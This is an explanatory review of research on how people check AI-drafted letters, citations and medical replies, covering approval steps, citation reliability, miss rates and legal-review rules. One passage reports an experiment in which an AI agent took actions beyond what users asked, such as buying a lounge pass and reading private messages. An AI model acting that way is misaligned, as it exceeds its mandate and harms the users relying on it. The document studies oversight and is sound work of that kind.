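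Showing passages from the rulebook might not help. The software Irons and colleagues used picked paragraphs by searching for the words in the AI's answer. A search like this for "new claims must arrive within 30 days" would favour paragraphs about deadlines over one about people in hospital. Irons and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people working from passages were faster than people searching the full text, but more likely to miss key information.

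To find the exception, the officer has to start from something other than the draft. The claimant's file contains a discharge letter that the draft never mentions, and asking why it is there could lead her to the rule. A drafting tool could prompt that question by listing the documents it found but did not use. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) applies a similar idea to summaries of sworn testimony. It treats AI errors as inevitable and focuses on showing human checkers omissions and unsupported claims. Such warnings can cover what citations miss, but only when the software detects that something is missing.

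### How often citations support the claim

When AI models do general research on the web, they often cite working, relevant pages that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models research questions online and write reports with links. Another AI model judged whether each linked page supported the facts beside it, and the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. With GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% were relevant, but the pages supported only 48% of the claims.

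The scoring was strict, since the judge counted a claim as unsupported whenever it was unsure. When a link came at the end of a passage, the software also treated it as the citation for every preceding sentence that had no link. Some of the failures may therefore reflect doubt about which sentences a link was meant to cover, though a reader faces the same doubt. The models are no longer the latest, so the figures describe the first half of 2026.

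More searching made citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of times a model could use its search tools from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and stayed on topic. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they combine too many pages. A long list of sources may therefore look thorough to a reader even when it doesn't support many of the claims.

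At these rates, checking only a sample of links is risky. If 77% of citations are sound and faults occur independently, a draft with ten citations has about a 7% chance of having no bad ones. If 95% are sound, the chance is about 60%.

A professional tool that searches a small, fixed collection may be much more accurate than one that searches the whole web. While preparing their experiment, Irons and colleagues gave a fairly small language model three articles and asked it for five details from each. One of the researchers judged all 15 answers accurate, so the team had to make up the errors. Fifteen answers are too few to establish an error rate, but the result suggests that figures from web research should not be applied directly to a tool that reads one claimant's file.

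The standard figures for commercial legal tools are already out of date. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford (2025) tested research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering, including some that vendors had marketed as free of hallucinations. Retrieval greatly reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models in another study.

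Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for the current versions of those tools. *Commit or Abstain?*, which discusses events as recent as October 2026, still relies on the Stanford figures. It also cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall steadily. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The comparison does not cover the legal tools, whose databases should protect against invented cases, but it is a reason not to assume that newer models have solved the problem.

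The evidence from medicine has a similar gap, since Lotan and colleagues did not test whether OpenEvidence's references supported its answers. A hospital or law firm that wants to know how often its own tool's references support its answers will probably have to measure that itself.

### Making a check cheaper

To check a statement, a reader has to identify its source, find the relevant passage, and decide whether that passage supports the statement. Good design can remove most of the searching, but the decision is harder to delegate to a tool, as the experiment with AI explanations showed.

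In their review, Blanchard and colleagues similarly argue that sources reduce the effort of checking an answer, while explanations may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. They also find that general warnings about AI errors have weaker and more mixed effects than features that make checking easier.

The simplest improvement is to give each claim its own link. When a paragraph has only one link at the end, the reader has to guess which sentences it covers. The software in Onweller and colleagues' study had the same problem. If the refusal letter had a single link to the whole rulebook after its last sentence, the officer would have to search for the rule on time limits herself. With a link from the statement about time limits to regulation 12, she would see the mistake as soon as she read the regulation.

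Showing the quoted passage beside the draft saves a further step. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people took 28% less time per judgement with passages than with the full article, and caught at least as many errors. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer excerpts tied to particular claims, partly because excerpts made checking easier. One liked seeing "exactly which part was taken from the source".

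A passage can also mislead if it is too short. Regulation 12 might contain the words "must notify the office within 30 days", which seem to confirm the draft. Only the heading above them would show that the rule is about changes of address. The officer needs to see the heading with the passage, along with a link to the full text.

Marks on unsupported statements show the reader where to look first. The red marks in Law and colleagues' experiment show how much this can help when the marks are perfect, but marks in real tools will not be perfect. Fang and colleagues report that current AI tools can help detect invented references but cannot yet verify whether a real source fits the claim. Such a tool would flag the invented "regulation 12B" but pass regulation 12, which exists, even if it did not support the statement. The officer might then assume that the unmarked statement had passed a check.

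Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, combine these features in a design for reports on medical scans. The paper is a technical proposal from the company Xylemed, not a trial, so it offers no evidence that doctors would catch more errors. The software would link statements in a report to the measurements, images and earlier scans behind them. If a draft said that a 7 mm lung nodule had not grown, the radiologist could go straight to the current and previous measurements. A separate component would flag unsupported claims, confusion between left and right, and contradictions between the findings and the conclusion. The radiologist would still review, edit and sign the report.

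As the company acknowledges in its paper, a statement that something is normal or absent may have nothing to link to, because no single image or measurement shows, for example, that the lungs are clear. For such statements, the design relies on standard templates, consistency checks and the radiologist's review. If the template fills in "normal" by default, the report can include a finding that nobody has checked.

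Templates have an advantage too, because they can catch some omissions. The proposed software would flag any required field the radiologist left empty. A template for refusing late benefit claims could likewise require the officer to record whether any listed exception applies, including a hospital stay. That would have caught the fault that no citation could reveal, but only if whoever wrote the template had thought of the exception.

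### Trust that has to be rebuilt

In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) found little sign that checking gave people lasting evidence about a tool, which would have let them check less over time. They studied 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. The participants explored literature with an AI tool of their choice and with two specialised ones, Research Rabbit and Elicit, while saying aloud what they were thinking. Eleven of the 15 had to keep re-establishing their trust by checking.

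One reason was that good and bad output looked alike. A neuroscientist in the study said of an irrelevant citation, "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection." Confirming that a paper exists doesn't show whether it belongs in the argument, so finding ten genuine references gives little assurance about the eleventh. Eight participants resorted to repeatedly checking authors, dates and citations by hand.

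Omissions were even harder to judge. Nine participants worried that they could not see where the tools got their material or how the tools selected it. One did not know how many databases a tool could search, and so could not report its coverage in a study with certainty. Without that information, a researcher cannot tell whether a missing paper was irrelevant, outside the tool's collection or overlooked.

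The study probably overstates how much people check in ordinary work, because thinking aloud in front of an observer encourages care. Kim and colleagues saw people click on sources 63.8% of the time in their own think-aloud sessions, but 25.8% of the time in the online experiment. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 peer reviewers of scientific papers and found that even they checked only selected citations and treated the task as a low priority. A single session is also too short to show whether trust would settle after months with the same tool.

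The 15 researchers did know their field. All of them used shortcuts to judge credibility, such as recognising an author's name or looking at the journal and the methods. One participant, an associate professor, doubted that students could tell whether the information was applicable. A benefits officer new to the rulebook would have the same difficulty telling whether the hospital exception applies.

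## What a required approval gives the professional

If sources lead the benefits officer to doubt the refusal letter, an approval step gives her a way to act on that doubt. It can provide the power to stop a draft, the power to change it, a record of who is answerable for it, and a sense of control.

Stopping for approval matters especially for letters, because nobody can unsend them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes interviews and a survey of software practitioners about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as write text. The practitioners cared about whether they could undo an agent's action and work out afterwards what had happened. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) reports that one user had cut supervision of an agent's outgoing messages to a single rule, "nothing sends without a human".

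The power to change a draft lets the officer correct the reference to regulation 12 and keep the rest of the letter. Without it, she would have to reject the whole letter over one bad citation. The record is usually a log entry with her name and the time, so a manager or a court can see whom to ask about the decision. Her sense of control is the feeling that she decided the outcome.

An office could set up the approval step for the refusal letter in very different ways.

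| What the step provides | Open version | Locked version |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | "Reject" ends the draft, and she writes her own letter | "Reject" sends the draft to a manager, and counts against her team's daily target |
| Power to change | She can edit every sentence | She can edit only the opening paragraph |
| Record | Her name, the time and her edits | Her name and the time |
| Sense of control | Probably high | Possibly just as high |

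In the locked version, an officer who knows that regulation 12 is the wrong rule cannot correct it and is worse off if she rejects the letter. She can still soften the opening and sign the refusal. The office gets its record and she may feel in control, but she has little power over the decision. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) similarly argues that a person who makes the final decision on whether to use an AI assistant's output does not necessarily control what the assistant does.

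### Forecasts that people could adjust

The idea that the two versions might feel much the same comes from experiments with statistical forecasts. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people tend to avoid a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than they do. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they tested letting people adjust the forecasts as a remedy.

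In their first experiment, 288 people predicted the maths test percentiles of 20 real American school students. They had nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to accept all of the model's forecasts unchanged or do without it, while other groups could make limited changes. A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted change.

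Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a different task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They asked 280 participants to predict how many bicycles people would hire in a given hour, with help from a model that was off by about 80 bicycles on average.

| Experiment | Permitted change to the forecasts | People who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first | None | 32% |
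| Dietvorst and colleagues, first | Any change, but to only 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first | Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second | None | 47% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second | Up to 10 percentiles each | 71% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second | Up to 5 percentiles each | 71% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second | Up to 2 percentiles each | 68% |
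| Bohlen and colleagues | None | 51.1% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Up to 50 bicycles each | 73.9% |

Letting people change forecasts by two percentiles can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5, but it attracted almost as many people as letting them change forecasts by ten. People also did not use all the freedom they had. Those who could move each forecast by ten percentiles moved it by five on average, and those who could move it by two moved it by 1.3. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more. They did not test limits below two percentiles or above ten, where the size of the allowed change might matter more.

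The preference also applies to forecasts made by people. In a further study, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants another person's forecasts instead of the model's. Allowing small adjustments raised the share who accepted the person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who accepted the model's from 46% to 69%.

Their third experiment, with 818 people, tested how using the model affected people's later choices and satisfaction. People who could adjust its forecasts were more satisfied than people who could not, and those limited to adjustments of ten percentiles were as satisfied as those who could adjust freely. Everyone then learned how far off their first forecasts had been and chose a method for a second round. Of those who had been able to make adjustments, 30% chose to use the model without any, compared with 12% of the others. Having some control seems to have made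 people more willing to give it up, although the others had made no forecasts of their own and so had not seen how badly they might do. If drafting tools have the same effect, a period of required approval could lead professionals to accept a tool that doesn't require their approval.

These experiments measured whether people would use a model, which is a form of reliance. Letting people make changes improved accuracy mainly because it persuaded more of them to use a model that forecast better than they did. The changes themselves often made the forecasts worse. An officer may be better placed to improve a draft, since she can read the hospital discharge letter that the tool overlooked. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits on changes may not help when people have important information that the model lacks. The locked version of the approval step would therefore be a poor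 choice for the refusal letter, even if officers were happy to use it.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the same student forecasts. They told 292 people that an algorithm and another person were equally accurate, then let them choose between the two. Participants who had to submit the forecast unchanged chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting participants adjust the forecast raised that share by seven percentage points. It also raised their confidence in the predictions they submitted from 41 to 48 out of 100, but made those predictions slightly less accurate (off by 18.0 percentiles on average instead of 17.4). Participants didn't learn during the experiment how well they were doing, just as an officer seldom hears what became of her letters.

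### Control over AI-written text

A forecast is a single number, so any adjustment changes the result, but a person can edit parts of a text without changing the decision it contains.

The few tests with language models give less clear results. In *Harnessing the Power of LLMs* (2023), people produced news headlines with different kinds of AI help. The researchers expected editing the AI's headlines to increase participants' sense of control, but found no significant difference. Most edits were minor, such as replacing "the state's" with "New Mexico". The researchers also blame their question, which asked whether participants could influence the final headlines, because participants could do so to some extent in every condition.

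In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a job cover letter with an AI assistant that suggested sentences. Half of them watched a video on how to use it, and the other half also learned how it worked. From qualitative observations of what participants did and said, the researchers concluded that people's sense of control may depend more on what a system lets them do than on how well they understand it. This fits the forecasting results, but the study didn't compare assistants with different controls.

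In *The Impact of Human Implication for AI-Supported Decisions*, Zinopoulos, Fahmi and colleagues (2025) varied the human's role directly, but in imagined situations. They randomly assigned 103 people to read 20 short stories in which the human had either a larger or smaller role. In one story, a baker needs a logo. In the version with more human involvement, the AI offers several logos, and the baker chooses one and asks a designer friend for advice. In the other version, the AI produces a single logo, and the baker uses it immediately.

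More involvement increased people's sense of agency, or feeling of control over what happens. In the stories about decision support, agency averaged 5.43 on a seven-point scale with more involvement and 4.73 with less. But overall trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the two groups. Within each group, people who felt more agency also tended to trust the AI more, so someone relying on a survey alone could have concluded that giving people a larger role raises trust. The tests may have missed a modest effect because, judging by their published degrees of freedom, they included only 51 to 56 people. The logo story also adds further options and a second opinion, so it changes more than who decides.

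In *AI and Agency*, Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish control over the process of using AI from control over outcomes, which they treat as the ability to do more of what one wants. In a nationally representative sample of American users of generative AI, people who felt more able to shape its output also felt more in control of their experience and reported larger gains in what they could do. Users reported both the control and the gains themselves, so the gains may partly reflect a generally favourable view of AI.

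Making the final decision may not be enough to make people feel that the work is theirs. *The Interviewer's Perspective* (Liu, Dai and McGrenere, 2026) studied 18 people who conducted practice interviews while an AI system suggested what to ask next. One version provided keywords on request, and another offered complete questions unprompted. The interviewers could ignore either, but they still described tensions over agency and ownership. They welcomed the AI as support but resisted it as an assessor or a competitor. A drafting tool that writes the whole letter before the officer has formed a view might cause similar discomfort, however much control it gives her over the draft.

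### What clinicians ask for

Professionals in high-pressure work say they want both an account of how the AI reached its output and the power to overrule it. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, and interviewed 11, about AI that recommends treatment or warns that a patient may deteriorate. In the survey, 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust, while only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. On a separate question, 79% also agreed that overreliance puts patients at risk.

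The interviewees insisted on having the final say. A nurse practitioner said of a supportive tool that "you should be able to override the tool's recommendation". An emergency physician described the right attitude as "trust, but verify". When Darla and colleagues showed them mock alerts, ten of the eleven preferred an opt-in design to an opt-out one, and seven preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the study behind the recommendation. The designs in each pair differed in several ways, so it is unclear which feature people preferred.

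Trust also depended on how ill the patient was. Three quarters of those surveyed would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care. The power to override may therefore matter most where mistakes do the most harm. A drafting tool could give an officer more room to intervene when it drafts a refusal than when it acknowledges that a form has arrived.

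Clinicians' belief that understanding a tool makes them trust it more is not evidence that it does, or that it should. Bohlen and colleagues showed some participants charts of how their model used the weather and the time of day, and 63.9% of them chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who saw no charts. The difference was not statistically significant, though the experiment was too small to detect a slight effect. Rismani and colleagues planted grammatical errors in the writing assistant's suggestions. People who learned how the assistant worked found it easier to use but left more of these errors in their letters. The researchers suspect that understanding the system led people to trust it too much.

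### Answering for what goes out

Apart from how control feels, professionals also have reason to want it because they answer for what they sign. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the case with the fictitious decisions, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty under this rule on two lawyers and their firm. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers have a gatekeeping role in ensuring that their filings are accurate.

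The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, applies lawyers' ethical duties to generative AI. How much a lawyer must verify an output depends on the tool and the task, but lawyers cannot rely on the tool alone in place of their own judgement. The opinion is guidance, not law, though state rules for lawyers largely follow the association's model rules. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, took a similar position in 2024, saying that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

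These duties apply whether or not the software has an approval step. A lawyer who copies text from a chatbot into a brief is as answerable for it as one who presses "approve" in a specialised tool. The approval step gives the lawyer a chance to check the text and records that they had it. That record can also count against the lawyer. If it showed thirty briefs approved in ten minutes, the lawyer would find it hard to argue that each had received a reasonable inquiry.

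The locked version of the approval step is therefore worse for a lawyer or doctor than for the benefits officer. A claimant would normally appeal the office's decision rather than pursue the officer personally, although the officer might face discipline at work. A lawyer who could edit only the first paragraph of a brief would be personally answerable for pages she could not correct. If she found an error in those pages, she could safely respond only by refusing to sign, so she must actually be able to stop the draft.

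### When review changes the rules

Human review can also change which legal rules apply to a text. California's AB 3030 covers clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's clinical information. These messages must include a notice that AI generated them and instructions for reaching a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Pressing "approve" without reading does not meet that wording, though it may leave the same log entry as a real review.

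Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act makes a similar exception for published text. Organisations must disclose that they used AI to generate or manipulate text informing the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. A council's AI-drafted public notice about flood risk could qualify for the exception. The provision doesn't cover a refusal letter to one claimant, because the letter isn't published.

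The refusal letter raises a different question under EU data protection law. As Sele and Chugunova explain, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Exceptions generally come with safeguards, such as the right to human intervention. The prohibition does not apply if an officer genuinely decides the claim. Under European regulators' guidance, the human involvement must be meaningful rather than token, so the locked version might fail the test.

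All three laws relax a requirement on the assumption that a person has done some work. A patient in California who receives a reviewed message may see no sign that AI drafted it, and so has less reason to question it. That is reasonable if a clinician read the message closely, but if she only clicked to approve it, the patient has lost the warning without getting a careful review in return.

### Mandatory or optional review

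No study appears to compare mandatory approval of AI drafts with optional review. Researchers would have to give similar professionals the same drafts and tool, require only some of them to approve each draft, and count the errors in what each group sent out.

The closest experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), concerns AI agents. Yan had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never"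 for each of four types of action.

Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, and participants who reviewed only the actions the model referred to them blocked 53.9%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. More importantly, the model happened to refer all seven excessive actions, so the experiment does not test what happens when a filter misses one.

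People who set their own rules blocked only about 40% of the agent's excessive actions, but their ratings of control did not differ reliably from those of the other groups. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they mostly kept the right to decide each case. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since nearly everyone in all three groups let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the result shows that people can feel in control without using that control to keep an agent within its task.

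*Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) studied CoSLR, a tool that helps researchers carry out systematic literature reviews, which survey the research on a question by a fixed method. CoSLR cannot continue until the researcher has approved the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report, but a single confirmation is enough each time. The study did not compare it with a version in which approval was optional. After about 15 minutes with the tool, 35% of the 63 participants reported high trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Some may have taken "additional" to mean beyond the required approvals, so this does not show that they would have skipped those approvals.

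In the same survey, 69.8% of respondents wanted more ways to intervene manually at stages such as choosing papers and combining findings, although they could already pause the process at three points and edit its output. A mandatory stop does not seem to satisfy people's wish to shape the work along the way.

Whether optional review would work as well probably depends on what the approval is for. It might preserve most of the sense of control, because people in the forecasting experiments valued being able to make changes, even though they often didn't make them in full. It could also give the officer the same power to edit any letter she opened. But she could stop only those letters, and the others would go out with no record that anyone had accepted them. In California, messages that no provider had read would still need the AI notice.

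Required approval need not be a constant nuisance. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* reports that people objected to being asked again about a step they had already approved, or being asked somewhere they could not answer, but not to approval requests in general. Asking for approval once per finished letter avoids the repetition, though approving thirty letters still takes time.

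Offices that cannot review everything may let software choose which drafts a person sees, usually those with a low confidence score. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, found that the same cut-off score flagged 0.9% of outputs in one configuration of the system and 41.0% in another, although the method of extracting the scores affected these figures. People who are promised that staff review uncertain cases therefore learn little about how many cases staff see, or whether these are the right ones. The refusal letter cites a real regulation and states a clear time limit, so it might well receive a high score and go out unread.

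## How often approvers miss errors

If the benefits officer must approve every letter, software doesn't have to pick out the doubtful ones, but the officer still has to notice that the refusal is wrong. The closest measurement of how often professionals notice such errors comes from doctors answering patients' messages.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

In 2025 Joshua Biro, Raj Ratwani and colleagues published a simulation in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. They gave 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, to 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. The physicians could edit each reply before sending it, though nothing went to a real patient. Four of the drafts contained errors. Biro and Ratwani's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal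 messages* describe them.

| What was wrong with the draft | What a physician needed to catch it |
|---|---|
| It misspelled the name of a medicine | A close reading |
| It gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current guidance |
| It failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent | A comparison with the symptoms in the patient's message |
| It took a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug | A diagnosis that the draft never mentioned |

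PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, 66.6% of the four faulty drafts. Only one physician addressed all four. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians missed each error.

Many of the physicians who missed an error had edited the draft. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty reply unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft without properly correcting the mistake. The benefits officer did the same when she softened the opening of the refusal letter. An office that counts edited drafts as checked would record all of these drafts as successfully reviewed.

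Afterwards, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. At least four of the 20 must therefore have called the drafts trustworthy but not accurate, perhaps because they trusted them as a starting point. The favourable ratings have some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts were not among the faulty ones. But all but one of these physicians had just sent at least one reply containing an error, so their trust is a poor guide to how well they were checking.

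With only 20 participants, the figures are imprecise. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the rate among similar physicians could plausibly be from about 43% to 82%. Four errors are also a very small sample of the mistakes an AI drafting tool can make, and easier or harder errors would have produced a different average. All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the study does not show how many mistakes they would have made in replies they wrote themselves.

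### A thousand drafts

If 40 of 1,000 drafts were faulty, a rate invented for this example, physicians who missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts would correct about 13 and send about 27. According to Biro and Ratwani, a primary care physician receives almost 50 messages from patients a day, so 1,000 drafts would cover about 20 days of messages. A physician who used every draft would send more than one faulty reply a day.

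Other experiments on checking AI output give lower miss rates, and the number of faulty drafts sent changes accordingly.

| Who was checking | Errors missed | Faulty drafts sent, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public with matching passages (Irons and colleagues) | About 19% | 8 |
| Members of the public with the full article (Irons and colleagues) | About 26% | 10 |
| Members of the public approving an AI agent's every action (Yan) | About 40% | 16 |
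| Members of the public with an AI explanation (Irons and colleagues) | About 59% | 24 |
| Physicians with AI-drafted replies (Biro and colleagues) | 66.6% | 27 |

Participants in Irons and colleagues' experiment only had to check statements about short articles, while the physicians had to judge medical advice as they tried to answer patients, so the results don't show that the public checks better than physicians. To learn its own miss rate, an office would have to test its staff on the kind of drafts they review.

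### From the simulation to live use

Real use differs from the simulation in ways that could raise or lower the miss rate. In the simulation, 22% of drafts were faulty, compared with 4% in the example above. Biro and colleagues suspect that even in their study, physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were sound. Someone who sees one faulty draft in 25 may become even less vigilant.

However, a doctor answering a real patient may remember that patient's history and has more reason to worry about the consequences. Doctors can also ignore the draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City, who used 19.4% of the AI drafts. If physicians in the example used a fifth of the drafts and chose them without regard to their faults, they would start from about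 eight faulty drafts and send about five of them.

Other evidence from live use also suggests that clinicians don't just approve drafts unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes low use of AI drafts in real-world pilots, where clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in the drafts can give physicians more editing to do. However, the physicians in the simulation edited many drafts and still left the errors in, so frequent editing in real clinics doesn't show that doctors there catch more errors.

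Surveys of users have a different weakness, because people can only report the errors they noticed. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write consultation notes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About half of the users considered the errors insignificant or minor, but that rating leaves out any errors they missed. If these doctors missed errors as often as the physicians in the simulation, and one of them found errors in 10% of notes, errors would actually be present in about 30% of that doctor's notes.

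### Three checkpoints and a quick confirmation

For researchers, the closest evidence is the survey about CoSLR, the literature review tool with three mandatory checkpoints. In that survey, 35% of participants reported high trust in the tool's unchecked output, 35% were neutral and 30% reported low trust. The average was 3.02 out of 5, the lowest score for any positively worded item in the survey.

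These figures measure what people said about checking, not how many errors they missed. Islam and colleagues also did not evaluate the quality of CoSLR's output, so it is unclear whether the trust was deserved. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether or how the checkpoints affected trust.

People who expected CoSLR to save them more time also tended to report more trust in unchecked output, although the correlation was modest (0.30). Islam and colleagues suggest that a general enthusiasm for AI could explain both answers. Among participants who identified as researchers, 30.0% reported high trust, compared with 43.5% of the others. The gap could be due to chance, because the groups were so small that the test could detect only a large difference.

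### Signatures on invented cases

A lawyer who signs a court filing is also approving it, and some of the errors the lawyer misses end up in public records. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fictitious citations. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The total was an estimated 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had reached 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

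Most of these decisions concern people who represented themselves, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. On 12 October 2026, Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, counted the American entries involving lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 so far from 2026. A British barrister's separate list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

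Some of the lawyers had used products made for their profession. In April 2026 a federal court in New York fined a lawyer $2,500 over a filing with seven fabricated cases, and Charlotin lists the tool as LexisNexis. In another case that month, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw. Vaquill AI quotes the appeals court as writing that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". But the tool is unknown for most American lawyers in the database, so the entries can't be used to tell which products produce more invented citations.

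Invented material has also gotten past more than one professional. For a criminal case that reached Georgia's Supreme Court in May 2026, the database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as AI users, along with two fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones. The Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

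A model can invent testimony as well as case law. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, ChatGPT made up police testimony that a lawyer then submitted in the appeal. Looking up citations would not expose that kind of error, so someone has to compare the brief with the trial record.

These counts don't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, how many invented citations they removed before signing, or how many remain unnoticed. The database counts decisions, some of which end with only a warning. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered.

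The database lists 462 decisions for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. The latest figures may still rise. The database grew by 150 decisions between 12 October and 23 November, more than the 117 it lists for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions must belong to earlier periods.

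Fewer invented cases would not necessarily mean that lawyers are missing fewer errors. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A judge who looks up the cases in such briefs will find them, so these errors are less likely to lead to a decision that the database would count.

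### Why approvers miss errors

Biro and Ratwani offer several explanations for missed errors from earlier research on people and machines, though their simulation did not test them separately. One is automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on automation. An officer might see the hospital discharge letter in the claimant's file and assume that the tool had already taken it into account. Another is automation complacency, a tendency to monitor a machine less closely as it becomes more reliable. After months of sound letters, the officer might not look through the file at all.

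The draft can also influence which possibilities an approver considers. Biro and Ratwani mention confirmation bias, which makes people less critical of a draft that agrees with what they expected, and functional fixedness, by which they mean that a suggested diagnosis makes it harder to consider less likely ones. A doctor who reads only the child's message might think of diabetes, but one who has just read a sensible reply about stomach viruses may not. By the same reasoning, an officer who starts from a finished refusal is less likely to ask whether the office should accept the claim.

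People who are repeatedly asked for approval can become habituated, which means they respond less as the requests continue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding tool, approve about 97% of its permission prompts. This high rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. But when nearly every answer is "yes", approving can become routine, whether or not the person has reason to trust the tool. Physicians who read 18 drafts in a simulation had little opportunity to form this habit, so habituation could be stronger in an office that approves thousands.

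Fluent prose removes some of the usual signs of error. A trainee who is unsure about a deadline may write a vague sentence or leave a query in the margin, while a language model can produce the wrong deadline as smoothly as the right one. Islam and colleagues suggest that fluent, confident and well-organised output may make people feel less need to check it, but they did not compare fluent text with clumsier text.

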